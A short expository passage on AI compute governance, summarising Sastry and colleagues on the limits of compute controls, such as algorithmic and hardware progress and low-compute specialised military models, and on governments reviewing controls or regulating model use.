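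Defenders of compute controls accept that the controls won't cover everything. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms and hardware among the limits, and recommend that governments regularly review which technologies they control. They also warn that some narrow models, such as certain specialised military systems, are dangerous despite needing little compute. Developers can train these models without a large cluster, so governments have to control some other input or regulate how people use the models.
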